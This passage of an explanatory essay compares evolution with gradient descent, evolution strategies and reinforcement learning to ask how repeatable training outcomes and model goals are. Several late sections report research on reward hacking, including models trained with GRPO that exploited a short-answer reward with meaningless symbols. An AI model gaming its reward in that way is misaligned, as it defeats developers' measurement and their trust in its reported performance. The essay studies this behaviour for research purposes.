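Here α is the step size, and each perturbation is weighted by its score. Suppose a model has one parameter, its current score is 5, and the score rises by 2 for each unit of the parameter. With σ at 0.1 and two perturbations, +1 and −1, the perturbed copies score 5.2 and 4.8. The weighted sum is 5.2 − 4.8 = 0.4, and dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 2, which is the slope. This method is useful when the score comes from a game and has no derivative to calculate. With many parameters, a few random directions give only a rough estimate of the gradient.

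### How selection on one trait moves another

Biologists have had a gradient rule of their own since the 1970s. Lande's equation gives the change in a population's average traits over one generation:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

The list z̄ contains the average value of each trait, and W̄ is mean fitness. As *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* explains, the selection gradient, ∇ln W̄, is the rate at which the logarithm of mean fitness rises with each average in z̄. G is the genetic covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries measure how much heritable variation each trait has, and its other entries measure how much two traits vary together genetically.

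*Visualizing genetic constraints* (2013) uses height and weight as an example. If only short animals breed, the breeding animals will also be lighter than average, even though nothing selected for weight. Here is a case with invented numbers in which tall animals do better. Let G have 20 for height and 30 for weight on the diagonal and 15 off it, in centimetres and kilograms, and let the selection gradient be 0.1 for height and zero for weight. Then

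- height changes by 20 × 0.1 + 15 × 0 = 2 centimetres
- weight changes by 15 × 0.1 + 30 × 0 = 1.5 kilograms

*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* calls the first kind of change direct and the second indirect. The indirect change can be larger than an opposing direct change. If weight is mildly harmful, with a gradient of −0.03, it changes by 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 kilograms, so the animals get heavier even though extra weight reduces their number of offspring. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, warns that this kind of prediction relies heavily on a bell-curve distribution of genotypes, which nobody can observe directly.

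A model's outputs can pull on one another too, because they all depend on the same parameters. Writing gradient descent as a change in outputs rather than parameters makes this visible. For a small step,

Δf(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) ∂L/∂f(xᵢ)

where f(x) is the output for input x and the sum runs over the training examples. K is the neural tangent kernel, a standard object in the theory of deep learning that *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats at length. To calculate K for two inputs, take each parameter in turn, multiply its effect on one output by its effect on the other, and add up the results. K is large when the two outputs depend on the parameters in similar ways.

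The arithmetic from the animal example also applies here. Suppose ηK is 20 between prompt A and itself and 15 between prompts A and B, and the loss falls by 0.1 for each unit rise in the output for A. A training step on A alone then raises the output for A by 2 and the output for B by 1.5, although B wasn't in the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses an equation of this type to study over-refusal, where models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

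If genes vary independently and all by the same small amount, and traits respond to genes as outputs respond to parameters, then G equals the kernel multiplied by that amount of variation. Real genes don't vary so evenly. Past selection has used up variation in some directions and left plenty in others, so G partly reflects the population's history.

The kernel can also change during training, though according to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), it stays nearly constant in sufficiently wide networks with suitable starting parameters and small steps. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) doubts that such a frozen kernel can explain what matters about deep learning. During fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the kernel seems to change only in part. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*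 (2025) found that a language model's kernel changed but its directions stayed remarkably stable, which suggests that the model mostly amplified features it already had.

If the same is true of post-training generally, the side effects of rewarding one behaviour depend a lot on the pretrained model. Two runs would tend to pick up the same unintended traits if they started from the same pretrained model, but might not if they started from different ones. The side effects would then be contingent in the sense that they causally depend on the starting model, but they would not be very unpredictable.

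### One equation for both processes

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives natural selection and gradient descent from a single identity. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is the trait and w is fitness relative to the population's average. The first term is the covariance between having more of the trait and leaving more descendants. The second term covers differences between parents and offspring, such as those caused by mutations that tend to shift the trait in one direction.

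In the squirrel example, 10 percent of the squirrels hid nuts, and they left 1.1 offspring for every one that the others left. If hiders score 1 and the rest score 0, the variance of the trait is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the hiders' relative fitness is about 0.099 higher. The first term is the product of these two numbers, 0.0089. The second term is zero because offspring behaved like a parent, so the hiders' share of the population rises from 10 to 10.9 percent.

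Variation times slope is also the form of Lande's equation. Frank writes it as Mf, where f is the force towards better performance and M is a matrix, the metric, that rescales movement in each direction. His full law is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

with b for bias and ξ for noise. As the variants in a population cluster more tightly around their average, the slope across them becomes an ordinary gradient, and the law for the population's average becomes a law for a single model. Momentum, which many training algorithms use to carry part of one step into the next, counts as bias. The processes differ in what fills each place:

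| | Force (f) | Metric (M) | Noise (ξ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of fitness across living variants | Covariance of traits in the population | Chance in mutation and survival |
| Plain gradient descent | Slope of the loss at the current parameters | The same step size for every parameter | None, unless batches of data are random |
| Evolution strategies | Slope estimated from scored perturbations | Spread of perturbations, usually set by the algorithm | Random choice of perturbations |

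The metric behaves differently in the first two rows. Strong selection removes the variation it acts on, so evolution in a favoured direction slows until mutation restores that variation. Training doesn't reduce a developer's step size in this way.

Frank states that the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The Price equation is true by definition, so it holds whether runs of a process always end in the same place or never do. Grimmer criticises the law for classifying algorithms without showing which evolutionary process could produce them, and for adding the noise term without deriving it from drift. The missing derivation is a serious gap for a question about repeatability, because the noise is what makes runs from the same start differ.

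### Same average step, different outcomes

In the one-parameter example above, the average step was 0.0009, but every surviving mutation moved the parameter by 0.01, about eleven times as far. Whitelam and colleagues saw this effect in a network with 256 hidden units and β set to 1,000, where individual runs looked little like gradient descent even though the average of 1,000 runs still tracked it.

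Smaller mutations make a run less random only when β is infinite. When β is finite, a run with smaller mutations needs more steps to cover the same distance, and the extra steps add back as much randomness as the smaller size removed. Both cases count as equivalent to gradient descent on average, but when β is finite, separate runs scatter even if the mutations are small.

Averages are even less informative if the loss has two valleys. If the valleys are at −1 and +1, with a ridge at 0, gradient descent with small steps from 0.1 always goes to +1. Noisy runs from the same start sometimes cross the ridge, so perhaps 60 percent end at +1 and 40 percent at −1. Their average is then 0.2, where no run has settled and the loss is almost as high as on the ridge. The average also no longer follows gradient descent, because it does so only while the runs are close enough together to have about the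 same slope. If each valley were a different goal, gradient descent from 0.1 would produce the same goal every time, but mutation would produce one goal in some runs and the other in the rest.

Ordinary training is noisy too, because each batch of data is a random sample, but the noise has a different pattern. If every example pushes two parameters in the same direction, batch noise moves them together, while mutation changes them independently. Batch noise also disappears once a model fits every example perfectly, but mutation continues. We therefore can't use the amount of scatter among evolving populations to predict the scatter among training runs, even where the average steps match.

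Evolution strategies can take steps similar to those of gradient descent and still reach different solutions. Salimans and colleagues used them to train a simulated humanoid, which sometimes learned to walk sideways or backwards. They never saw this with a standard gradient-based method. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) points out that evolution strategies maximise the average reward of all the perturbed copies, which favours parameters that still work after small random changes. Humanoid walkers trained with gradient-based reinforcement learning were significantly less robust to such changes than those trained with evolution strategies.

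The role of chance also depends on whether one follows a lineage or a population. Grimmer proves that a large asexual population can change deterministically while each lineage within it wanders at random. In his example, a maze of equally fit genotypes has one exit to higher fitness. A single lineage finds the exit by luck, but the population reaches it at a time fixed by its starting point and mutation rate. Gradient descent with Grimmer's drift noise follows one lineage, and recovering the whole population takes many runs, weighted by how well each lineage reproduced. Separate runs could therefore end in different places even though the population in the model would evolve the same way every time. Real populations are less repeatable than the model because they are finite and, like Lenski's bacteria, may have to wait a long time for a rare mutation.

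## Does it matter that mutations are random and gradient steps are not?

Mutations happen whether or not they would help, so a useful one may take a long time to appear and then be lost by chance. Gradient descent calculates which changes would help and makes them all at once, so ordinary training on text lacks one of the main sources of chance in evolution. Reinforcement learning has a very similar source of chance, because a model can be rewarded only for behaviour it happens to try.

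### Waiting for a useful mutation

In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether a virus makes bacteria resistant to it or a few bacteria are already resistant before they meet it. They grew many small cultures of *E. coli* separately and added the virus only at the end. If the virus caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of becoming resistant, and the cultures would contain similar numbers of resistant cells. Instead, many had none and a few had hundreds. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, explain that the cultures differed because the mutations happened at different times. If a culture starts from one cell and doubles ten times, a mutation at the start leaves 1,024 resistant cells, while a mutation after eight doublings leaves four.

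A useful mutation also has to survive while very few individuals carry it. J.B.S. Haldane worked out the odds in 1927, using a method that Ronald Fisher had applied to genetics five years earlier. Suppose a large population stays the same size, so that ordinary individuals leave one surviving offspring on average. Carriers of the mutation leave 1 + s on average, and the actual number varies at random (following a Poisson distribution). Let p be the chance that the mutation never dies out. It dies out only if the line of every offspring dies out, which gives

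1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When s is small, the solution is close to

p ≈ 2s

A mutation with a 1 percent advantage therefore has about a 2 percent chance of surviving. With a 10 percent advantage, the rule gives 20 percent and the full equation gives 17.6 percent. A third of these quite valuable mutations disappear in the first generation. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, points out that because of such chance losses, populations under the same selection may adapt through different genes.

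*Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* simulated 200,000 new mutations at each of many values of the advantage s, and the chance of survival fell below the rule's 2s as s grew. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version of the rule, 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. A useful mutation is therefore more likely to vanish if a few lucky individuals produce most of the next generation.

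When a mutation arises rarely and is often lost, the wait for a copy that survives can be very long and can vary widely between populations. Suppose a mutation that gives a 5 percent advantage occurs once in every billion births. In a population of one million, it arises about once in 1,000 generations and survives one time in ten, so the average wait is 10,000 generations. But a tenth of such populations would have it within about 1,050 generations, and another tenth would wait more than 23,000. At generation 10,000, the mutation would be established or spreading in 63 percent of the populations and missing from the rest, although selection favoured it equally in all of them. Growth on citrate needed several events of this kind in the right order.

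### Will two populations take the same first step?

Usually more than one useful mutation is available. If there are n of them, and each population takes whichever establishes itself first, mutation i wins with a probability proportional to its chance of survival, and so to its advantage sᵢ. The chance that two populations pick the same one is

P = Σᵢ (sᵢ / S)²

where S is the sum of all n advantages. Krug (2022), in the lecture *How predictable is evolution?*, compares this to rolling two dice. If all the mutations are equally good, the dice are fair and match with probability 1/n. Unequal advantages load both dice in the same way, so they match more often. Orr (2005), in *The Probability of Parallel Evolution*, found that the average under fairly general conditions is

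P = 2/(n + 1)

With nine beneficial mutations available, two populations take the same first step 20 percent of the time (2/10), compared with 11 percent if every mutation were equally likely. With 99 available, they do so 2 percent of the time (2/100), compared with 1 percent.

Das and Krug (2022), in *Unpredictable repeatability in molecular evolution*, spell out what a calculation like this assumes:

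- The populations start out genetically identical.
- Useful mutations are so rare that one takes over before the next appears.
- Each of the n mutations occurs at the same rate.
- The advantages are small, so that survival is proportional to s.
- Very large advantages are extremely rare, as in the tail of a bell curve.

Orr's result also covers only the first mutation to take over, and it is an average over many possible sets of advantages.

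Rokyta, Joyce and colleagues (2005), in *An empirical test of the mutational landscape model of adaptation*, tested Orr's theory on a virus that infects bacteria. They started 20 populations from one ancestral genotype, let each acquire a beneficial mutation, and found nine different mutations. One spread through six populations, another through five, another through three, and the other six through one each. Of the 190 possible pairs of populations, 28 shared a mutation, or about 15 percent, not far from the predicted 20 percent.

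But the theory was wrong about which mutation would win. It predicted that the fittest of the nine would win in about six populations, but that mutation won in only one. It required a change from the DNA letter G to T, whereas the two most frequent winners required one from C to T, which happens roughly eight times as often in this virus and its relatives. When Rokyta and colleagues took mutation rates into account, their results became 21 times more probable under the theory. A mutation's success therefore depended on how often it arose as well as on how much it helped.

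The assumption about large advantages also often fails. Das and Krug show that if one or two mutations are far better than the rest, two populations can have a good chance of evolving the same one, however many alternatives exist. They analysed 48 mutations that help *E. coli* resist an antibiotic and found that a match was more likely at the three higher doses than at the lowest, because stronger selection had widened the gaps between the mutations. But when one or two mutations are far better than the rest, the chance of a match varies widely between sets of mutations that are statistically similar, so a result from one species may not help predict evolution in a close relative.

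All these figures concern exact mutations. Two populations can start with different mutations and still end up with the same trait, as many of the bacteria adapting to lactose did. A 2 percent chance that their mutations match therefore doesn't imply a 2 percent chance that their behaviour does.

### Gradient descent without the waiting

Biologists sometimes use "gradient" adaptation to mean an imaginary process in which the fittest available mutation always wins. Two populations that started out the same and adapted this way would always evolve the same way. Gradient descent is even more regular. If nine small changes would each lower the loss, it makes all nine in the same step, the most helpful ones by the largest amounts. Unlike natural selection, it doesn't have to wait for a change to arise, and it doesn't lose one because the first carrier happened to die.

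The simplest form of gradient descent, called full-batch, calculates the loss on the entire training set before each step. Two runs with the same starting parameters and the same arithmetic therefore take the same steps and end at the same model, so Orr's 20 percent does not apply to them.

Developers rarely train this way, because a full pass through the data for every step would be very slow. But the randomness of ordinary training isn't essential to getting a good model. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) describes an image classifier trained on full batches. Its accuracy on new images was about 75 percent at first, some 20 points lower than with random batches, but changes to the training closed the gap.

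Gradient descent, however, uses only the slope at the model's current position, so it can't find an improvement that requires one large change past worse intermediate states. A mutation can occasionally make such a change. The duplication that put the citrate transporter next to a new genetic switch was a single large change, and half of it would have been useless.

### Random starts and random batches

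A process can be very sensitive to its starting point even if none of its steps are random. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a partly trained network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single parameter was enough to lead the copies to different solutions separated by a region of higher loss, although both performed about equally well. The same change made later did not have this effect. In ordinary training, the random choice of batches can also lead runs to different solutions in this way.

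Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random parameters. This suggests that post-training that starts from one pretrained model will be more repeatable than pretraining from scratch. However, Kwok and colleagues also found that additional pretraining made a language model less stable in some cases. They measured differences in parameters, loss and internal representations, so two copies that diverged may still have behaved alike.

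Starting parameters can also determine when a model learns something. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. At the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned one of the tested skills, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. At smaller sizes, some runs never learned it, and the others learned it at very different times.

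The ability appeared suddenly in each successful run, when the parts of the model that select which earlier words to use began selecting the right ones. Copying these attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump gave it most of the ability. A run before the jump looks much like a population waiting for a mutation. But larger models learned sooner and more reliably, so an experiment on small models may exaggerate how much chance matters in large ones, at least for abilities that reduce the training loss.

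*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split when networks trained on addition were tested on longer numbers than those in their training data. At many model sizes, the training runs fell into a group that did well and a group that did badly, instead of spreading around an average.

### Reinforcement learning needs an example to reinforce

A simple version of reinforcement learning makes this update after each attempt:

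θ ← θ + ηA ∇ln π(a)

Here a is what the model did, π(a) is the probability the model assigned to a, and A is how much better the attempt scored than average. The update makes a more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Averaged over everything the model might have done, the update points in the direction that most increases expected reward. But a behaviour that the model produces once in a million attempts directly affects training only on that one attempt, however large its reward. The equivalence proofs for mutation have the same weakness, because they describe the average step rather than a particular run.

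Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of trying some behaviour on each attempt, and training consists of 100,000 attempts. If nothing else changes that chance, the probability that a run discovers the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

So about 10 percent of runs discover it, and the other 90 percent never get the opportunity to reinforce it. Other starting probabilities give very different results:

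| Chance per attempt | Runs that discover the behaviour in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | More than 99.99 percent |

Runs differ mainly in whether they discover behaviours that are expected to turn up about once per run. Much rarer behaviours hardly ever appear, and much more common ones appear in practically every run. More training shifts this range towards rarer behaviours, so with ten million attempts instead of 100,000, nearly every run would find the one-in-a-million behaviour.

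The calculation is a simplification. Learning a related skill may make a model far more likely to produce the behaviour, and training on something else may make it less likely. A model that produces the behaviour once also may not keep it, just as a new mutation may not survive. One success may raise the probability only slightly, and the model may not produce the behaviour again before training ends.

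Training can also reinforce a rewarded behaviour too quickly. Suppose behaviours A and B both earn some reward, but B earns more. The model starts out equally likely to choose either, and each choice of A halves the chance of choosing B next time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. The chance of never choosing B is then 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, which approaches 29 percent. In more than a quarter of runs, the model settles on the worse behaviour without ever trying the better one. If the chance of B instead falls more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, the chance of never choosing B shrinks towards zero, and the model eventually tries B in every run that lasts long enough.

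*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves more generally that a method that learns from its own attempts can be sure of finding the best action only if it responds slowly to repeated choices of an inferior one. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) recommends collecting attempts with a separate rule that chooses every action reasonably often. This works when there are a handful of actions, but a language model can write far too many different answers for any rule to try them all.

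The starting probabilities come from earlier training. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a small amount of cheating in the examples a model copied before reinforcement learning was enough to start reward hacking in models that otherwise resisted it. If those examples raise the chance of cheating from one in a million to one in 10,000, the share of runs that discover it rises from 10 percent to practically all, as the table shows. Two companies could use the same reinforcement learning and get different results because of a few examples in their earlier data.

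Developers can therefore also predict some of the variation. *SimHack* (2026) uses a few completed runs to estimate how often a model samples each type of behaviour and how strongly training then reinforces it. It uses these estimates to simulate new training recipes and predict when at least half of a model's attempts will be hacks. Similarly, Rokyta and colleagues improved their predictions by adding mutation rates to their model of the virus.

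The analogy with mutation exaggerates the role of chance in pretraining, where the text supplies examples regardless of what the model does. It is a reasonable guide to rare behaviours in reinforcement learning, and someone who dismissed it there because "gradient descent isn't random" would expect too much consistency.

### Swapping the methods on language models

Several teams have fine-tuned the same language models with both evolution strategies and gradient-based reinforcement learning, usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and the update makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. GRPO introduces randomness when the model chooses each word, whereas evolution strategies introduce it by randomly changing the parameters.

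*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on seven models trained to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies did better on all seven, using only 30 perturbed copies of a model at each step. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, solved 0.1 percent of the puzzles before training, at most 0.5 percent after GRPO and 14.4 percent after evolution strategies. One would expect this if GRPO had almost no correct answers to reinforce. Changing the parameters can produce a copy that solves more puzzles, even if the original model would almost never have written those answers.

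The team then rewarded a larger model for short answers and ran each setting four times. Evolution strategies gave more consistent results than GRPO, even though the method relies on random mutation. Qiu and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the final reward was 15.5 times higher with GRPO, but that figure compares GRPO's most variable setting with the least variable setting of evolution strategies. At the settings with the highest average rewards, 0.911 for GRPO and 0.919 for evolution strategies, the standard deviations were 0.038 and 0.008, a ratio of about five.

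GRPO also sometimes hacked the reward by answering with a few meaningless symbols when there was little or no penalty for moving away from the original model. A larger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies had no such penalty and produced no hacks. Qiu and colleagues offer two plausible hypotheses. GRPO chooses every word at random, which gives it many chances to find a hack. Evolution strategies favour parameters that still work after small random changes, so a fragile hack would score badly. The reported averages and standard deviations leave out the runs that hacked, so they don't show how often each method learned to exploit the score instead of giving short answers, which is the difference that matters most for goals.

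In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the large advantage over GRPO that Qiu's team found for evolution strategies on Countdown. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qiu's team got 37.3 percent from evolution strategies and at most 14.8 percent from GRPO, while Abdi's team got 53.0 percent from evolution strategies and 56.4 percent from GRPO. The gap between the two teams' GRPO scores was larger than the gap between the two methods in either team's results. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may be responsible. This is a warning for anyone forecasting what a competitor's model will be like, because much can depend on details that both sides would regard as minor.

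They also tested what the models forgot. With evolution strategies, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell by about 10 percent from its best level as training on Countdown continued, while with GRPO it stayed stable. Most of the improvement on Countdown had come by step 200, but the forgetting continued afterwards. By step 500, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. The study measured forgetting on only one older task, and using more perturbed copies would probably have made the updates less noisy.

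In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a model with about four billion parameters on four tasks, using either evolution strategies or GRPO. The two methods reached similar accuracy. After the first task, evolution strategies had moved the parameters a distance of 87, compared with 1 for GRPO. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of around 0.0001 (identical directions would give 1). Yet models on the straight line between the two solutions also performed well.

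Most parameter changes have little effect on the score, so evolution strategies let them accumulate at random, much as genetic drift does with mutations that neither help nor harm. For a pure random walk, the expected distance is about

√(α²Td/N)

where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of parameters and N the number of perturbed copies. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, this gives 87, almost exactly the distance measured. Nearly all the movement was therefore wandering, and a small remainder did the learning.

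Wandering that doesn't affect one task can affect another. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of Countdown accuracy just after training on Countdown was 0.7 points for evolution strategies and 4.9 for GRPO. The GRPO figure is partly measurement error, because the untrained model's scores also varied by 2.1 points in those runs. After training on three more tasks, the standard deviation on Countdown was 8.8 points for evolution strategies and 3.8 for GRPO. Three seeds are very few, but evolution strategies gave consistent results on a task while selection acted on it and less consistent results afterward, much like the bacteria that were nearly equal on glucose and very unequal on maltose.

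### From methods to goals

These experiments don't show that natural selection is more repeatable than gradient descent. Evolution strategies average 30 trials before every step, so they never depend on a single lucky mutation surviving. Pretraining had also already determined much of what the models could do.

Nearly orthogonal updates don't imply different goals either. Two models can differ in billions of parameters that don't affect their goals, or in a few that affect them greatly, and the angle between their updates can't show which is the case. Puzzle scores can't show this either, because models with different goals can earn the same score. The hacked short answers are better evidence of a goal, but a string of meaningless symbols may be just a habit that training reinforced, without any wider goal.

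A direct test would use a task on which two goals earn equal reward, like the video game in which the coin was always at the edge of the level. Researchers would train many models with each method, move the coin, and count how many models in each group went after it. Four runs per method would be too few. If one run in ten produced a model with an unusual goal, there would be a 66 percent chance that none of the four did, and researchers would need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

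## Does it matter that evolution acts on a population and training on one model?

Each run in that test would correspond to a whole population, although a run contains one model and a population can contain millions of organisms. This difference matters less when useful mutations are rare, because the population is then nearly uniform and so resembles a single model. It matters more when several variants compete or coexist, because a population can then try alternatives side by side and drop one that did well early on, while a single model can follow only one path.

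### When a population also follows one path

The mutation from the last section, which gives a 5 percent advantage, takes an average of 10,000 generations to get established in a population of one million. It then spreads to practically everyone in about 500 generations. So for roughly 95 percent of the time, no versions of the gene are competing, because nearly every individual has the same one.

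Jain, Krug and Park (2011), in *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes*, show that a population moves through genotypes one at a time when Nμ ≪ 1, where N is the population size and μ is the rate of the relevant mutations. (Nμ is 0.001 in the example.) This is much like a model moving from one set of parameters to the next. The fact that evolution has a population and training doesn't therefore counts against the analogy only if the population contains different variants at the same time.

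### Genetic drift and batch noise

Even when nothing favours one variant over another, its frequency changes from generation to generation by luck. In a diploid species, such as flies or humans, each individual has two copies of most genes, so N individuals carry 2N copies. If every copy in the next generation is a random draw from the current ones, drift changes the frequency p of a variant with variance

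p(1 − p)/2N

When a variant is at 50 percent frequency among 1,000 flies, chance typically changes that frequency by 1.1 percentage points in one generation (a variance of 0.000125). Among ten flies, the typical change is 11 points.

Random batches add a similar kind of noise to training. Each example gives its own estimate of the slope for a parameter, and the computer averages the estimates from a batch of B examples. If single estimates have variance σ², the average has variance

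σ²/B

Suppose the true slope is 2 and an estimate from one example is typically off by 10. Averaging over a batch of 100 examples reduces the typical error to 1, and a batch of 10,000 reduces it to 0.1.

Doubling the population size halves the variance from drift, just as doubling the batch size halves the variance of the gradient estimate. But drift can remove a variant permanently, whereas later batches can reverse a parameter change caused by an unlucky batch. Developers can also reduce the noise by lowering the step size. Each step adds variance η²σ²/B to the parameter, where η is the step size, σ² is the variance of the gradient across examples, and B is the batch size. Covering a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total variance is proportional to η/B, and halving the step size reduces it as much as doubling the batch size.

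Population size also determines how many new mutations appear. Batch size has no such effect in pretraining, where more text per step gives one model a better estimate of the gradient. Reinforcement learning is an exception because its batches consist of the model's own attempts. Doubling the attempts per step gives the model twice as many chances to produce a rare behaviour, much as doubling a population doubles its supply of mutations.

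### Clonal interference

In a large asexual population, a second useful mutation often appears before the first has finished spreading. The two groups of cells can't combine their genes, as sexual organisms can, so one group has to lose. Biologists call this competition clonal interference. It is common in Lenski's bacteria, and Krug shows a chart of 42 mutations rising and falling in one of the 12 populations. *Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics*, a 2013 review, describes an experiment on 40 yeast populations in which useful mutations arose faster in larger populations, but each was less likely to survive the competition.

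Clonal interference makes it harder to predict whether a particular mutation will take over when it is halfway through its rise. In simulations of evolving pathogens, *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of adapting pathogens and host immunity* found that a variant spreading alone was very likely to take over, but one with competitors could lose to a fitter variant. Yet clonal interference can make the outcome more repeatable when evolution is replayed, because the best of the competing mutations tends to win each time.

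Jain and colleagues worked this out for a small fitness landscape with three possible first mutations. Two of them bring a small advantage s₁ and lead on to the best genotype. The third brings a larger advantage s₂ but leads to a lower peak, which a population can leave only through two further mutations at once. When mutations are rare, the chance of taking the third is

s₂/(s₂ + 2s₁)

or about 56 percent with the values they used. As the population grows, the chance approaches 100 percent. In their simulations, 11 of 20 populations of 1,000 took the tempting first step, and so did 19 of 20 populations of 10,000. After 10,000 generations the small populations were fitter on average, because more of them had avoided the trap. The large ones were more repeatable mainly in the sense that nearly all of them got stuck in the same place.

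### Why the largest populations can be less predictable

Ronald Fisher expected adaptation to proceed at a regular pace in large populations. In a 1958 passage that Krug quotes, Fisher compared such populations to a bubble of gas, which obeys the gas laws because it contains billions of molecules. *Predictability of evolution depends nonmonotonically on population size* (Szendro, Franke and colleagues, 2013) found that the route adaptation takes becomes more regular as populations grow, but only up to a point.

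They used a fitness landscape measured in the laboratory. It covers eight mutations in the black mould *Aspergillus niger*, each harmful on its own, which can occur in 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Researchers had managed to isolate 186 of these and measure how fast they grew, and they gave the missing 70 a fitness of zero. Szendro and colleagues then simulated asexual populations evolving on this landscape many times over, and measured unpredictability by the entropy of the paths they took:

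S = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of runs that follow path j. Entropy is zero if every run takes the same path, 0.69 if the runs divide evenly between two paths, and 1.39 if they divide evenly among four.

As population size increased, entropy first fell and then rose again. The simulations used populations from 128 to about 8 million and a mutation rate of one in 100,000 per site per generation. In a population of 128, a given mutation appears about once in 780 generations, so whichever useful one comes first has little competition. In a population of 8 million, it appears about 80 times per generation, so the best single mutation is always available and should win every time.

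But a population of 8 million also produces double mutants. A given pair of mutations arises in a single birth about once in 1,250 generations, or about 26 times in a simulation of 32,768 generations. A pair can be useful even if each mutation alone is harmful, so double mutants open paths that smaller populations can't take. Eight sites also allow 28 pairs of mutations but only eight single ones. According to *Optimal population size allows maximum predictability of evolution* (2013), a news report on the study, predictability declines again because there are so many combinations.

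The first turning point is proportional to 1/μ and the second to 1/μ². If mutations were ten times rarer, a population would need to be ten times larger to reach the first and 100 times larger to reach the second. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* reached consistent results by analysing how populations cross fitness valleys. In a separate model, *Evolutionary Processes in Finite Populations* (2012) also found that populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the most common path. Eight sites are very few, but Szendro and colleagues saw the same pattern on simple artificial landscapes, so it probably isn't specific to the mould.

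The rise in randomness at large population sizes should have no counterpart in pretraining. Gradient descent doesn't sample double jumps, so larger batches should make it less random. In reinforcement learning, more attempts could produce rare and surprising behaviours that a smaller run would never find, and these might differ from run to run.

### Algae, bacteria and worms

Lachapelle, Reid and Colegrave (2015), in *Repeatability of adaptation in experimental populations of different sizes*, tested the effect of size on single-celled algae in salty water. They started from six genotypes and kept six populations of each at three sizes, 108 in all, for about 200 generations. They then divided the variation in growth rate among adaptation, history and chance, much as Travisano's team had done with bacteria on maltose:

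| Effective population size | Adaptation | History | Chance | Measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39 percent | 19 percent | 27 percent | 15 percent |
| 50,000 | 79 percent | 4 percent | 8 percent | 10 percent |
| 400,000 | 81 percent | 2 percent | 11 percent | 6 percent |

The figures leave out one genotype at the two smaller sizes, because all its populations there died.

Populations with the same ancestor differed by about the same absolute amount at all three sizes. Chance accounted for a larger share of the total in the small populations mostly because they adapted less, which made the total smaller. The effect of history did depend on size. The variance in growth rate among the genotypes was 0.26 before the experiment, and afterwards it was 0.30 in the small populations and 0.016 in the largest. In Beatty's terms, larger size reduced dependence on the past but did little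 to reduce unpredictability from identical starts.

Schenk, Zwart and colleagues (2022), in *Population size mediates the contribution of high-rate and large-benefit mutations*, compared 72 populations of about 2 million *E. coli* with 24 populations of about 200 million. They raised the dose of an antibiotic as the bacteria adapted, and after about 500 generations they sequenced one random clone from each population. Clones from large populations had more mutations in common overall, but clones from small populations were more alike in their large deletions and duplications of DNA.

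This is probably because these large changes are frequent but not very useful. The team estimates that they arise about 320 times as often as useful changes to a single DNA letter but provide about a third of the benefit. In small populations they often win by appearing first, while in large ones they lose to more useful changes through clonal interference. Either frequency or usefulness can therefore make evolution repeatable, but with different results.

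One deletion had lasting consequences because it removed a gene that could, after the right mutation, break down the antibiotic. The deletion brought almost no benefit but spread because it happened so often, partly because of a repeated stretch of DNA that researchers had introduced when they built the gene's carrier. The deletion was twice as common in small populations as in large ones. The mutation that activated the gene appeared in 63 percent of large populations and 8 percent of small ones, and populations with this mutation ended up about ten times as resistant as those that had lost the gene. In one large population, cells with the deletion seemed to have taken over by generation 100, but a rare group of cells that still had the gene acquired the activating mutation and drove them extinct.

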